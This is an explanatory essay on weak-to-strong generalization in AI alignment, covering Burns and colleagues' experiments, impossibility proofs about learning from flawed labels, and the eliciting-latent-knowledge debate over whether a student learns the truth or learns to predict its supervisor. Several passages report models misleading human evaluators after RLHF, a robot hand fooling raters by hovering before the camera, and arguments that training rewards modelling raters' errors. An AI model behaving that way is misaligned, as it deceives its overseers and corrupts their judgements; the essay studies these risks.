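# Do worst-case impossibility results undermine weak-to-strong generalization as an alignment strategy?

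## Training a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained on labels from a less capable supervisor, becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Researchers study it mainly for its possible use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Most alignment methods depend on people judging what a model produces. As models take on work that people cannot reliably judge, those judgements will contain more mistakes, and developers will want the model to learn what the judges intended without learning their mistakes. Theorists have proved that no training method can guarantee this if the mistakes may take any form.

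### Why people will be weak supervisors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and acquires much knowledge about the world. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it with a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A standard way to fine-tune for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

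This works well while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could not reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. An even larger output appeared in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They did not have to follow the argument, because the hypothesis, unlike "this program does what the user wanted", has an exact formal statement. Experts had already vetted that statement, and several independent programs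 confirmed that the code proves it.

People already misjudge much smaller pieces of work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators' error rate on a model's programming answers rose from 31.3% before RLHF to 45.7% after it. RLHF had made the model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at programming.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is judging whether a body of safety research shows that a new model is safe to deploy. A model trained on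 such flawed judgements will make errors that later human reviewers are also unlikely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues see two candidate remedies. One is scalable oversight, which improves the supervision itself, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into several easier ones. The other is generalization, which means training the model on tasks people can supervise and relying on it to do well on tasks they can't. Weak-to-strong generalization is an example of the second, and Burns and colleagues regard it as a complement to scalable oversight.

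### The experiment that stands in for the problem

Nobody can yet run the real test, in which people supervise a model that surpasses them in every area and someone else knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman one. Their procedure has three steps.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels from one half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels the other half, and gets some of it wrong.
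2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training data.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no versions of 22 public language datasets. In one, the model predicts whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The other two tasks were chess puzzles, where the model predicts the best move, and reward modelling, where it predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

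The design assumes that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the model much. A large pretrained model probably already knows enough to judge the science answer, so the labels only have to indicate that judging it is the task. Alignment researchers call this elicitation, in contrast to teaching a model something new.

Burns and colleagues score the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

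$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A PGR of 0.8 means that the student recovered 24 of the 30 points between them, so it scores 84%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained only on true labels. Computing PGR requires true labels, both to measure accuracy and to train the ceiling model. Researchers have these labels in the experiment, but nobody will have them for the tasks that motivate it.

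On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers actually align models, where students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

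Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student towards a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, so that the student can hold on to a confident disagreement. In symbols, the target for an input $x$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor, $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's rounded answer (0 or 1), and $\alpha$ rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor puts the chance that an answer is correct at 0.3 and the student leans towards "correct", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The supervisor's "probably not" has turned into a "probably".

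With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly reduced the smaller students' performance. The rounding step assumes a known balance of yes and no answers, which restricts the method to tasks with few possible labels. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Later methods have reached higher PGRs on particular tasks, up to 97% in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

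A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues point to two differences that could make their results too optimistic. Their student models had no special practice at predicting small models, but future models will have learned a great deal about how people think and write, so they may copy human errors more easily. Pretraining text written by people also probably contained material much like the test questions, so the students' knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit.

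An experiment on images tested the second difference. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a newer student model pretrained without category labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require the student to have seen the task solved in pretraining. The first difference remains, and it is more troublesome for alignment.

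### Two things the student could learn

It is surprising that a student can outperform its supervisor, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, and a student that matched them perfectly would have a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still describes the finding as counterintuitive for this reason. The student could learn different things from the same labels, and much depends on which of them it learns.

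*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the two main possibilities with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and to predict well it has to work out what will really happen in the room. The developers add a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and train it on the answers of people who have watched the video and seen the list of actions.

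The component could learn to imitate the supervisor. It would predict what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and give that answer, mistakes included. Christiano and colleagues call such a component a human simulator. Or it could become a direct translator, which puts what the system has inferred into human terms. The system might represent the room as a record of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond in the record and gives the matching answer, whatever a person watching the video would say.

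If nobody enters the vault, a person would answer that the diamond is still there, and the imitator and the direct translator would both output the same answer. If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, all three answers would be that it is gone. The imitator and the direct translator would get identical training scores however many examples like these were added, because when the supervisor is right and the system has understood the situation, the answer a person would give is also the true one.

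Suppose the thief replaces the diamond with a convincing glass copy. The system predicted the picture by predicting the swap. A person watching sees a diamond and says yes. The imitator also outputs yes, while the direct translator outputs no. If this case appears only after training, the labels don't determine which answer the developers will get. If it appears during training with the person's mistaken "yes" as its label, the label counts against the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues note that training would then favor the component that copies the mistake.

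A direct translator can still be wrong, since it reports what the system takes to be true and the system may be mistaken. In the earlier example, a perfect imitator of the supervisor would score 60%, while a direct translator should score near the 90% ceiling. The student scored 84%, so it corrected far more of its supervisor's errors than it added, but the score alone doesn't show which errors it kept.

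### Guarantees and averages

The claim that a training method "works" can mean two things. It can be a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every truth and every pattern of supervisor error that the stated assumptions allow. For the vault, the guarantee might be that the component answers correctly whatever the thief does, and a single trick that fools it would refute this. The claim can also be about average performance under a stated probability distribution over truths and errors. For example, it might be that the component answers correctly in 99% of break-ins when each kind of break-in occurs at a given rate. A single successful trick does not refute this claim, because it counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

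Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case. They discard a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a strategy suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to find another. Burns and colleagues provide evidence about average cases. They report accuracies over test sets and medians over datasets, obtained with the kinds of error that small language models happen to make.

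An impossibility result rules out a worst-case guarantee only under the assumptions of its proof. Earlier proofs showed that learning can fail when a model begins with random weights. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes that starting assumption and proves that weak-to-strong generalization is achievable if pretraining has already put the model in a favourable region, though the gains level off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

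There are two opposing positions on whether worst-case impossibility results undermine weak-to-strong generalization as a strategy for aligning models that surpass their human supervisors. The first is that they do, because a capable model can predict the patterns in human errors, so training on human labels will reward it for predicting people instead of reporting the truth. The second is that they don't, because human errors are nothing like those an adversary would choose, and a pretrained model already represents the truth prominently enough for imperfect labels to pick it out.

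## What the impossibility results prove

The general impossibility proofs all construct a situation in which two different truths produce identical training data. A student trained on that data will be the same in either case, so it can't be right in both. Other results sometimes cited alongside these concern the limits of particular training methods and leave open whether a better method exists.

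### Two truths behind one set of labels

Suppose a student has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and there are two possible answer keys, A and B. The keys agree on 800 questions and give opposite answers to the other 200. The supervisor gives the agreed answer on the 800, follows A on 100 of the disputed questions, and follows B on the other 100. Whichever key is correct, the supervisor is wrong on the 100 questions where it followed the other key, so its error rate is 10%.

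The student has the questions and the supervisor's labels. Even if it also has the information that the truth is one of these two keys, nothing in the labels indicates which. The keys disagree on every contested question, and there are only two possible answers, so any answer the student gives is wrong under exactly one key. Its mistakes on these questions under A and under B therefore always add up to 200.

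| What the student does on the 200 contested questions | Error if A is true | Error if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the supervisor's label | 10% | 10% |
| Follows A on 150 and B on 50 | 5% | 15% |
| Follows A on all 200 | 0% | 20% |

In general, write $\eta$ for the supervisor's error rate (0.1 here) and let the keys differ on a share $2\eta$ of cases. For any student $h$,

$$\text{err}_A(h) + \text{err}_B(h) \ge 2\eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max\{\text{err}_A(h),\, \text{err}_B(h)\} \ge \eta.$$

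The first relation is an inequality because a mistake on an uncontested question counts under both keys. The argument holds for a student of any size, however it learns, and also for students that answer at random if "error" means expected error. So no method can guarantee that the student beats the supervisor. If training on true labels would give perfect accuracy, a student that always follows A has a PGR of 1 when A is true and −1 when B is true.

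No method has a better worst case than copying the supervisor. Copying also fits the supervisor's labels perfectly, while each answer key matches only 90% of them. Someone who cared only about worst-case guarantees would have no reason to prefer another method.

Learning theorists have known versions of this result for decades. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) credits Kearns and Li with showing in 1993 that, in several adversarial models, the share of corrupted data is essentially a floor on any learner's error. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that when the adversary can change only labels, a student can get arbitrarily close to this floor, provided it has enough labels and the true function belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

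Blanc's student must also be allowed to answer at random. Suppose the two keys disagree on only one question, which makes up 20% of cases, and the supervisor answers it "yes" half the time. A student that always gives it the same answer will be wrong on 20% of cases under one of the keys, while a student that says "yes" half the time will be wrong on 10% under either. Blanc notes that the error doubles this way only when a few inputs come up very often.

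### Control over where the errors fall

In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) calls the general technique the method of induced distributions. The proof uses two candidate truths and a corruption designed so that the learner receives data from the same distribution under both. Collecting more data therefore doesn't help the learner tell them apart.

Kearns and Li used it against an opponent that can replace whole examples, inputs as well as labels. Suppose a common input makes up 90% of cases and a rare one makes up the other 10%, and the candidate truths disagree only about the rare one. The opponent replaces each example it corrupts with the rare input and the wrong label. If it corrupts one example in eleven, or about 9.1%, then honest examples of the rare input also make up 10/11 × 10%, or about 9.1%, of the data. The learner sees the rare input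 with each label equally often, so it can't tell which label is correct. In general, no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ when the opponent controls a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the examples.

Random mistakes are far less harmful. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, below one half, regardless of the case. Diochnos shows that the rate at which a hypothesis $h$ disagrees with the labels is then

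$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,\text{err}(h).$$

If a supervisor gets 30% of labels wrong, the true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases disagrees with 34%. The true rule still fits the labels best, so a student with enough of them can find it.

The same holds against an opponent who can't choose which labels are open to attack. In one model that Diochnos discusses, chance selects the labels, and the opponent decides whether to flip each one. Learning needs no more data in this model than when every selected label is flipped automatically. But an opponent who can choose which examples to alter may need to alter only a modest number to make the best-fitting hypothesis catastrophically bad.

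For example, if answer key A is true and the supervisor makes its 10% of mistakes at random, about 180 of its labels on the 200 contested questions will match A and about 20 will match B. A student that knows both keys can easily choose between them. The proof of the lower bound requires the labels to split 100 to 100, which random mistakes at a 10% rate would almost never produce. To produce that split, the supervisor has to be wrong on half of the contested questions and right on all the others.

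### Two worlds that look the same without true answers

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example showing that the problem can arise without an opponent. The example uses numerical predictions instead of yes-or-no labels. Each case is described by three fair, independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 predicts $2u + z + v$. The student has access to $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so training it on the supervisor's predictions produces $2u + z$.

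The true value is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in the plus world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the minus world. Because the flips are independent, a prediction's mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and the true ones.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 13/4 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 45/4 |
| Its student's error | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 17/4 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 33/4 |
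| Effect of training the student | worse by 1 | better by 3 |

The whole difference comes from $v$, which the student leaves out in both worlds. This hurts the student in the plus world, where the supervisor has the right coefficient on $v$, and helps it in the minus world, where the supervisor has the sign wrong.

The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the trained student are identical in the two worlds. A second supervisor, which predicts $-2u + z - v$, has the same results with the worlds swapped. Even with unlimited inputs and any number of students trained on mixtures of the two supervisors, a developer without true answers could not tell the worlds apart. Any rule for judging whether supervisor 1's student has improved on supervisor 1 will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

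The student in this example is still the stronger model in one sense, since training it on true answers would bring its error down to 1 in either world. But the loss in the plus world depends on the student being unable to fully represent the truth. Li and Cai show that if a student of this kind can represent the truth, it never does worse than the supervisor whose labels trained it. It remains uncertain which supervisor, or which mixture, to use. The plus world is therefore an odd model of a superhuman student, because it requires the human to have a relevant feature that the student lacks.

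A developer can also do better than both supervisors without knowing which world they are in or which supervisor to trust. If the developer trains the student on the average of the two supervisors' predictions, $u$ and $v$ cancel and the student learns $z$. Its error is 9/4 in both worlds, compared with 13/4 for the better supervisor in each. The improvement comes entirely from the averaging, since the averaged labels already have an error of 9/4.

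### Moving a piece of the error into the truth

Li and Cai's example is one case of a simple trick. Write the supervisor's prediction as the truth plus an error, $g = f + e$. Then for any function $h$,

$$g = f + e = (f + h) + (e - h).$$

This adds $h$ to the truth and subtracts it from the error. The supervisor's prediction doesn't change, so the labels and any student trained on them stay the same. Setting $h = -u - 2v$ turns the plus world into the minus world. Similarly, switching the truth from answer key A to answer key B on the 200 contested questions makes the supervisor's 100 correct answers there wrong and its 100 wrong answers correct.

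If there were no limit on the supervisor's error, $h$ could be anything, and the truth could be the opposite of every label. The lower bound assumes only that the supervisor is wrong on at most a share $\eta$ of cases. Two possible truths can then still differ on a share $2\eta$ of cases. Improving on this bound requires an assumption about which errors are likely or which truths are plausible.

Comparing several supervisors is only a partial substitute. Their disagreements show how their errors differ, but not the error they share, because it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. Li and Cai show that this shared error can change which mixture of supervisors is best. If human judges tend to make the same mistake, consulting more of them will not reveal it.

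### What correct labels can settle

A few true answers can distinguish the possibilities. In Li and Cai's example, one noise-free answer is enough, because the true values in the two worlds always have opposite signs. With the answer keys, one true answer to a contested question eliminates a key. A fifth of the questions are contested, so true answers to ten randomly chosen questions will include at least one contested question about 89% of the time.

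More generally, whether a student beats its supervisor depends on one unknown number. Let $s$ be the student's prediction and $q = g - s$ the part of the supervisor's prediction that the student fails to absorb. Writing $\langle \cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the average product over cases and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average square, the student's improvement is

$$\|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\langle f, q\rangle.$$

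A developer can compute everything in the formula except $\langle f, q\rangle$ from unlabelled data. For supervisor 1, the formula gives 6 − 5 − 2⟨f, v⟩. The average ⟨f, v⟩ is 1 in the plus world and −1 in the minus world, so the results are −1 and +3, as before. The developer needs correct labels only to estimate this average, which is much easier than learning the task from scratch.

In Li and Cai's simulations, 100 to 110 labels were enough to tell, with 90% reliability, whether training on each of up to 256 supervisors would help, provided the same unknown number decided every case. When the unknown numbers were independent, the requirement rose from 175 labels for two supervisors to 749 for 256. Choosing the best mixture of supervisors also gets harder as their number grows, but not as the student's representation gets larger. These results assume squared error and a student whose output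 is a linear function of its labels, such as a final layer trained on a frozen network. All the experiments used synthetic data.

Two further conditions matter more for alignment. First, the labels have to cover the cases in question. If a type of case comes up once in a thousand, a random sample of 100 labels will miss it about 90% of the time. Second, the labels have to be correct on average. Li and Cai point out that if the supposedly correct labels carry an unknown bias, the same argument applies to them, because moving a component from the bias into the truth would not change anything the developer observes. On the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the checking labels may contain the same errors as the training labels.

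### Limits on particular methods

Some other results concern a particular training method and don't involve a worst-case opponent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can't move far from its supervisor's accuracy without disagreeing with it. They measure both error and disagreement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. For classifiers that give every possible answer a probability above zero, they show that

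$$\left|\,\text{student's error} - \text{supervisor's error}\,\right| \le C\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the disagreement between supervisor and student and $C$ is a constant. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels minimises $d$, so it also shrinks the room for improvement.

They prove a similar bound for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The student's calibration error lies within $2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$ of the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 to 2. When their disagreement $d$ is 0.01, the two errors differ by at most 0.2. A student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too.

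Yao and colleagues tested this with small GPT-2 and Pythia models that learned to pick the less harmful of two responses. When they trained students for longer on the weak labels, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. But the bound is symmetric, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor may be better or worse. Yao and colleagues also prove that, under stronger assumptions, it will be better. In practice, these results favour stopping training early or using an objective that allows the student to disagree, such as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues.

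Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found a similar limit in a simpler model, a network with a random first layer where training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor is narrow and learns the true function as well as its width allows, while the student is infinitely wide. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, but no lower. Without early stopping, the student reproduces its supervisor. They prove this for equations that approximate the networks, and their simulations match the equations closely. A tenfold reduction in error is a large gain, so the result limits how much weak-to-strong generalization can achieve but is not evidence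 that it fails.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a different approach, label refinement. Developers put examples of the weak labels in the strong model's prompt, have it write new answers, and train it on those answers instead of on the weak labels. This should help if the strong model can infer from flawed examples what the supervisor wanted.

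Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model mixes several hidden concepts, such as a desirable and an undesirable persona, and that aligning it changes only the proportions of the mixture. The weak labels come from the right proportions, but the weak supervisor expresses each concept imperfectly. Under these assumptions, direct training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, because the result mixes two biased sources. Refinement does better, since the strong model writes the new answers using its own version of each concept. But the examples in the prompt rarely rule out the unwanted concepts completely, so some error in the proportions also persists.

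Somerstep and colleagues then describe a procedure that does converge to the right answer. It learns the concepts from the strong model's own data and the proportions from the weak labels, then matches the two and recombines them. The concepts must be distinguishable in the data, and the supervisor's version of each concept must resemble the strong model's version of that concept more than its version of any other. They call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks, but they tested a simple version with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and four smaller models as supervisors. Direct training taught the persona but reduced accuracy somewhat, and refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona. The matching procedure taught the persona and preserved accuracy.

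Here the data contains the information the student needs, but the two popular methods fail to extract all of it. The obstacle is different from the one with the answer keys, where the information is missing from the data and no method can get around that.

### "No guarantee" and "will fail"

Each result depends on its premises, and they differ a good deal.

| Result | What it needs | What it rules out |
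|---|---|---|
| Two answer keys | Errors placed so that two possible truths fit the labels equally well; no correct labels | A guaranteed error below the supervisor's |
| Kearns and Li | An opponent who replaces inputs and labels in a share ε/(1+ε) of examples | A guaranteed error below ε |
| Li and Cai | Squared error, a linear student, no correct labels, and a truth the student can't fully represent | Knowing whether a given student beats its supervisor |
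| Yao and colleagues | A classifier that ends up close to its supervisor | A large gain without disagreement |
| Oliveira and Paquette | A random first layer and a supervisor limited only by its size | An error below the square of the supervisor's |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Hidden concepts whose proportions shift, and biased weak labels | Exact recovery of the truth by direct training or refinement |

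None of these results implies that students typically fail. The lower bound shows that every method fails to beat the supervisor under some truth, but that truth can differ between methods. In the example, no single truth makes every method fail, since a student that follows key A makes no mistakes when A is true. The proof assigns no probabilities to truths or errors, so it supports no claim about average performance. Even if the two keys were equally likely, a student that got the uncontested questions right would average a 10% error, the same as its supervisor.

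The results also do not show that a student with a good prior fails. A prior is whatever leads the student to favour one possible truth over another before it sees the labels, and pretraining might supply a good one. If key A is in fact much more likely than key B, a student that leans towards A will beat its supervisor on average, although it will do worse in the rare cases where B is true.

The proofs show that a supervisor's accuracy, a large stock of unlabelled data and a capable student are not enough to justify confidence in weak-to-strong generalization. Two possible sets of true labels can both be consistent with all of these and still differ on the cases that matter. A developer who expects it to work has to give a reason why the rival set is unlikely, or find correct labels that rule it out.

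## The case that a capable student will learn to predict its supervisor

Predicting what the supervisor would say, rather than what is true, always fits the labels perfectly, and no adversary has to construct this alternative. Most people who think human supervision will fail on hard problems expect a capable model to learn to predict the supervisor.

### Reasoning about the labeller

Paul Christiano described the underlying distinction in *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015), six years before the vault story. Suppose people label videos by what appears in them. A system could learn to reason about the labeller, predicting which label a person would assign, or it could learn to reason as the labeller does, connecting descriptions to scenes roughly as a human brain does. Both systems would label a video of an apple correctly. But suppose a video shows no apple, only a written offer of $100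 to anyone who labels it "apple". The second system would not answer "apple", but the first might, because some labellers would take the money.

Christiano thought the outcome would depend on the kind of simplicity that training rewards. A search for the shortest program would tend to find one that reasons about the labeller, because a short program can run for a very long time and so can simulate a person in detail. A small circuit can do too little computation for that, so a search for small circuits would tend to find ones that reason as the labeller does.

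Christiano and colleagues examined this question more closely in the vault story. When every training label is correct, the human simulator and the direct translator fit the labels equally well, and developers might favour the translator by penalising complexity. This looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the system's concepts to human ones.

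However, the direct translator gets longer as the system's picture of the world gets more detailed, while the model of a person does not. If the system represents the world in terms of low-level physics and is asked how many people are in a room, the direct translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to people. At some point it becomes longer than a description of how a person would answer. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks.

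A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. The direct translator can look up what the system has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. But if the system uses 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean consulting a great many of them, and simulating a person may take less computation. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty because they couldn't rule out a training set with questions hard enough to make simulation slower.

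They also considered rewarding answers that rely on facts the system computes early. The system has to work out that a thief took the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show afterwards, so the direct translator should answer sooner. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera so well that nobody will notice a theft. The system can then infer that a person will believe the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the thief will take it. A component trained to answer as early as possible may therefore answer "safe".

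The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which rewards components whose answers vary more. The human simulator can get around this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. This makes its answers vary, although they are still guesses a person would make.

These are worst-case counterexamples, not predictions. They show that correct labels and a general preference for simplicity aren't enough to guarantee a direct translator. Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

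### Mistakes that break the tie

When the labels contain systematic errors, the two candidates no longer get the same score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. He describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of human answers will therefore also predict the errors. Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about the world rather than about any particular learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would only predict the errors more reliably.

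This argument depends on what human errors are like, so it is not a worst-case one. Showing that people don't err like adversaries would not refute it. Yudkowsky expects people to fail at alignment in practice, because they have limited time and the first critical attempt has to work. He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle.

Christiano and colleagues think developers have several promising ways to deal with systematic errors. Suppose training needs 10,000 labels and would favour the direct translator if all of them were correct. An error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. To reach that rate, developers could skip questions on which people aren't confident, have another AI point out how a person might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that influence the result most.

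These remedies suit questions that careful people can answer almost perfectly. A supervisor who gets 10% of labels wrong makes errors a thousand times as often as a supervisor who gets one label in 10,000 wrong.

### What it costs to ignore the mistakes

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows when copying a supervisor's mistakes explains the labels better than treating those mistakes as noise.

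One explanation of the supervisor's yes-or-no labels is better than another if it lets us send the labels in fewer bits to someone who already has the questions. The first part of the message describes a rule for answering the questions, and the second part corrects the rule's answer wherever the supervisor's label differs.

Suppose the rule gives the true answers and the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time. If the sender can't foresee which labels are wrong, the corrections cost an average of

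$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits per label.}$$

Now add a model of the supervisor that takes $K$ extra bits to describe and cuts this cost to 0.2 bits. For example, it might pick out a tenth of the questions on which the supervisor is wrong about 81% of the time, leaving an error rate of about 2% on the rest. Each label now costs 0.269 bits less, so with $n$ labels the longer rule gives the shorter message when

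$$n > \frac{K}{0.269}.$$

| Extra bits to describe the supervisor ($K$) | Labels needed if errors cost 0.2 bits per label | Labels needed if errors cost 0.4 bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 18,600 | about 72,500 |
| 200 | about 740 | about 2,900 |

If the errors are random, no model of the supervisor can reduce the cost.

Pretraining on human text could make $K$ small. A student that knew nothing about people would probably need much more than 5,000 bits, which at 8 bits per character is about 625 characters, or a paragraph on how people go wrong. A language model has already learned many common misconceptions, because predicting what people write requires it, so it may need only the equivalent of a short phrase that points to this knowledge. For example, 200 bits is 25 characters, enough for "what a rater would say". Christiano and colleagues thought a model would almost inevitably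 reuse its knowledge this way if developers train the question-answering component jointly with the rest of the system.

$K$ can even be negative. The calculation assumes that the imitator contains the true answers as well as a model of the supervisor, but an imitator could leave out the translation of the system's knowledge into answers. If that translation takes more bits than describing a person, the imitator takes fewer bits overall and is favored from the first label, even if the supervisor makes no mistakes.

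The student can also learn individual patterns in the supervisor's errors without modeling a whole person. A pattern such as "raters accept detailed citations without checking them" might take 50 bits to describe. If it picks out 1% of the questions and the supervisor gets all of those wrong, it saves about 0.034 bits per label, which offsets the 50 bits after about 1,500 labels. So a student could report the truth on most questions and copy only the mistakes that are common enough to be worth describing.

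Predicting the supervisor better doesn't always make the student's answers worse. In the first example, the most likely label on the difficult tenth of questions is the wrong one. A student that always gives the most likely label will get all of them wrong, and its 10% error rate will be no better than the supervisor's. But a model of the supervisor could also reach 0.2 bits by identifying a group of questions, a fifth of the total, on which the supervisor is wrong exactly half the time. The student would then have no reason to prefer the wrong answer. With yes-or-no labels, imitation makes the student's answers worse where the student can recognise cases that the supervisor gets wrong more often than right.

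If this account is correct, more predictable errors make imitation more likely because they increase the saving per label. More labels increase the total saving, and a better model of people lowers $K$. Developers usually improve systems with more data and more knowledgeable models, both of which would make this problem worse. How well real models can predict human errors is an empirical question.

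### Training doesn't search for the shortest message

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the student will learn the best explanation of the labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a pretrained model and makes many small adjustments, each of which improves the fit to some of the labels. It doesn't compare all possible rules and choose the one with the shortest message. Developers also often stop training early and use a limited number of labels. What the student learns depends on what the model could already do and what it picks up first.

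Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents this dispute between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training pushes an AI to model the rating process instead of adopting the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but thinks it depends on empirical facts about deep learning. She cites experiments in which networks learned well from very noisy labels, though critics dispute what those experiments show about systematic errors.

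Simplicia also discusses a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still went to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. The question matters for human errors because the equivalent fix is to supply correct labels for cases that people get wrong. Developers can do this only if they can find such cases and someone knows the answers.

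In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered Yudkowsky's item 20 as the standard reply to Simplicia. Davis answered that he didn't think he understood it yet. He agreed that searching all possible programs for the one that got the most reward would find one whose only goal is to seize control of the reward. But he thought the details of real training, including pretraining, regularisation and early stopping, could make a big difference. Existing language models seemed to him to reason the way people do, rather than to reason about people.

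From there the two argued mostly in character, Wentworth as Doomimir and Davis as Simplicia. Wentworth warned that he himself wouldn't necessarily say everything Doomimir said, so not every line reflects what its writer believes.

Wentworth's Doomimir argued that the argument also applies when search is limited. People can easily predict that a bribe might change a labeller's answer, so a capable model should be able to as well. A model can also learn a rater's systematic errors one at a time, long before it has a full model of the rater. In his example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human raters.

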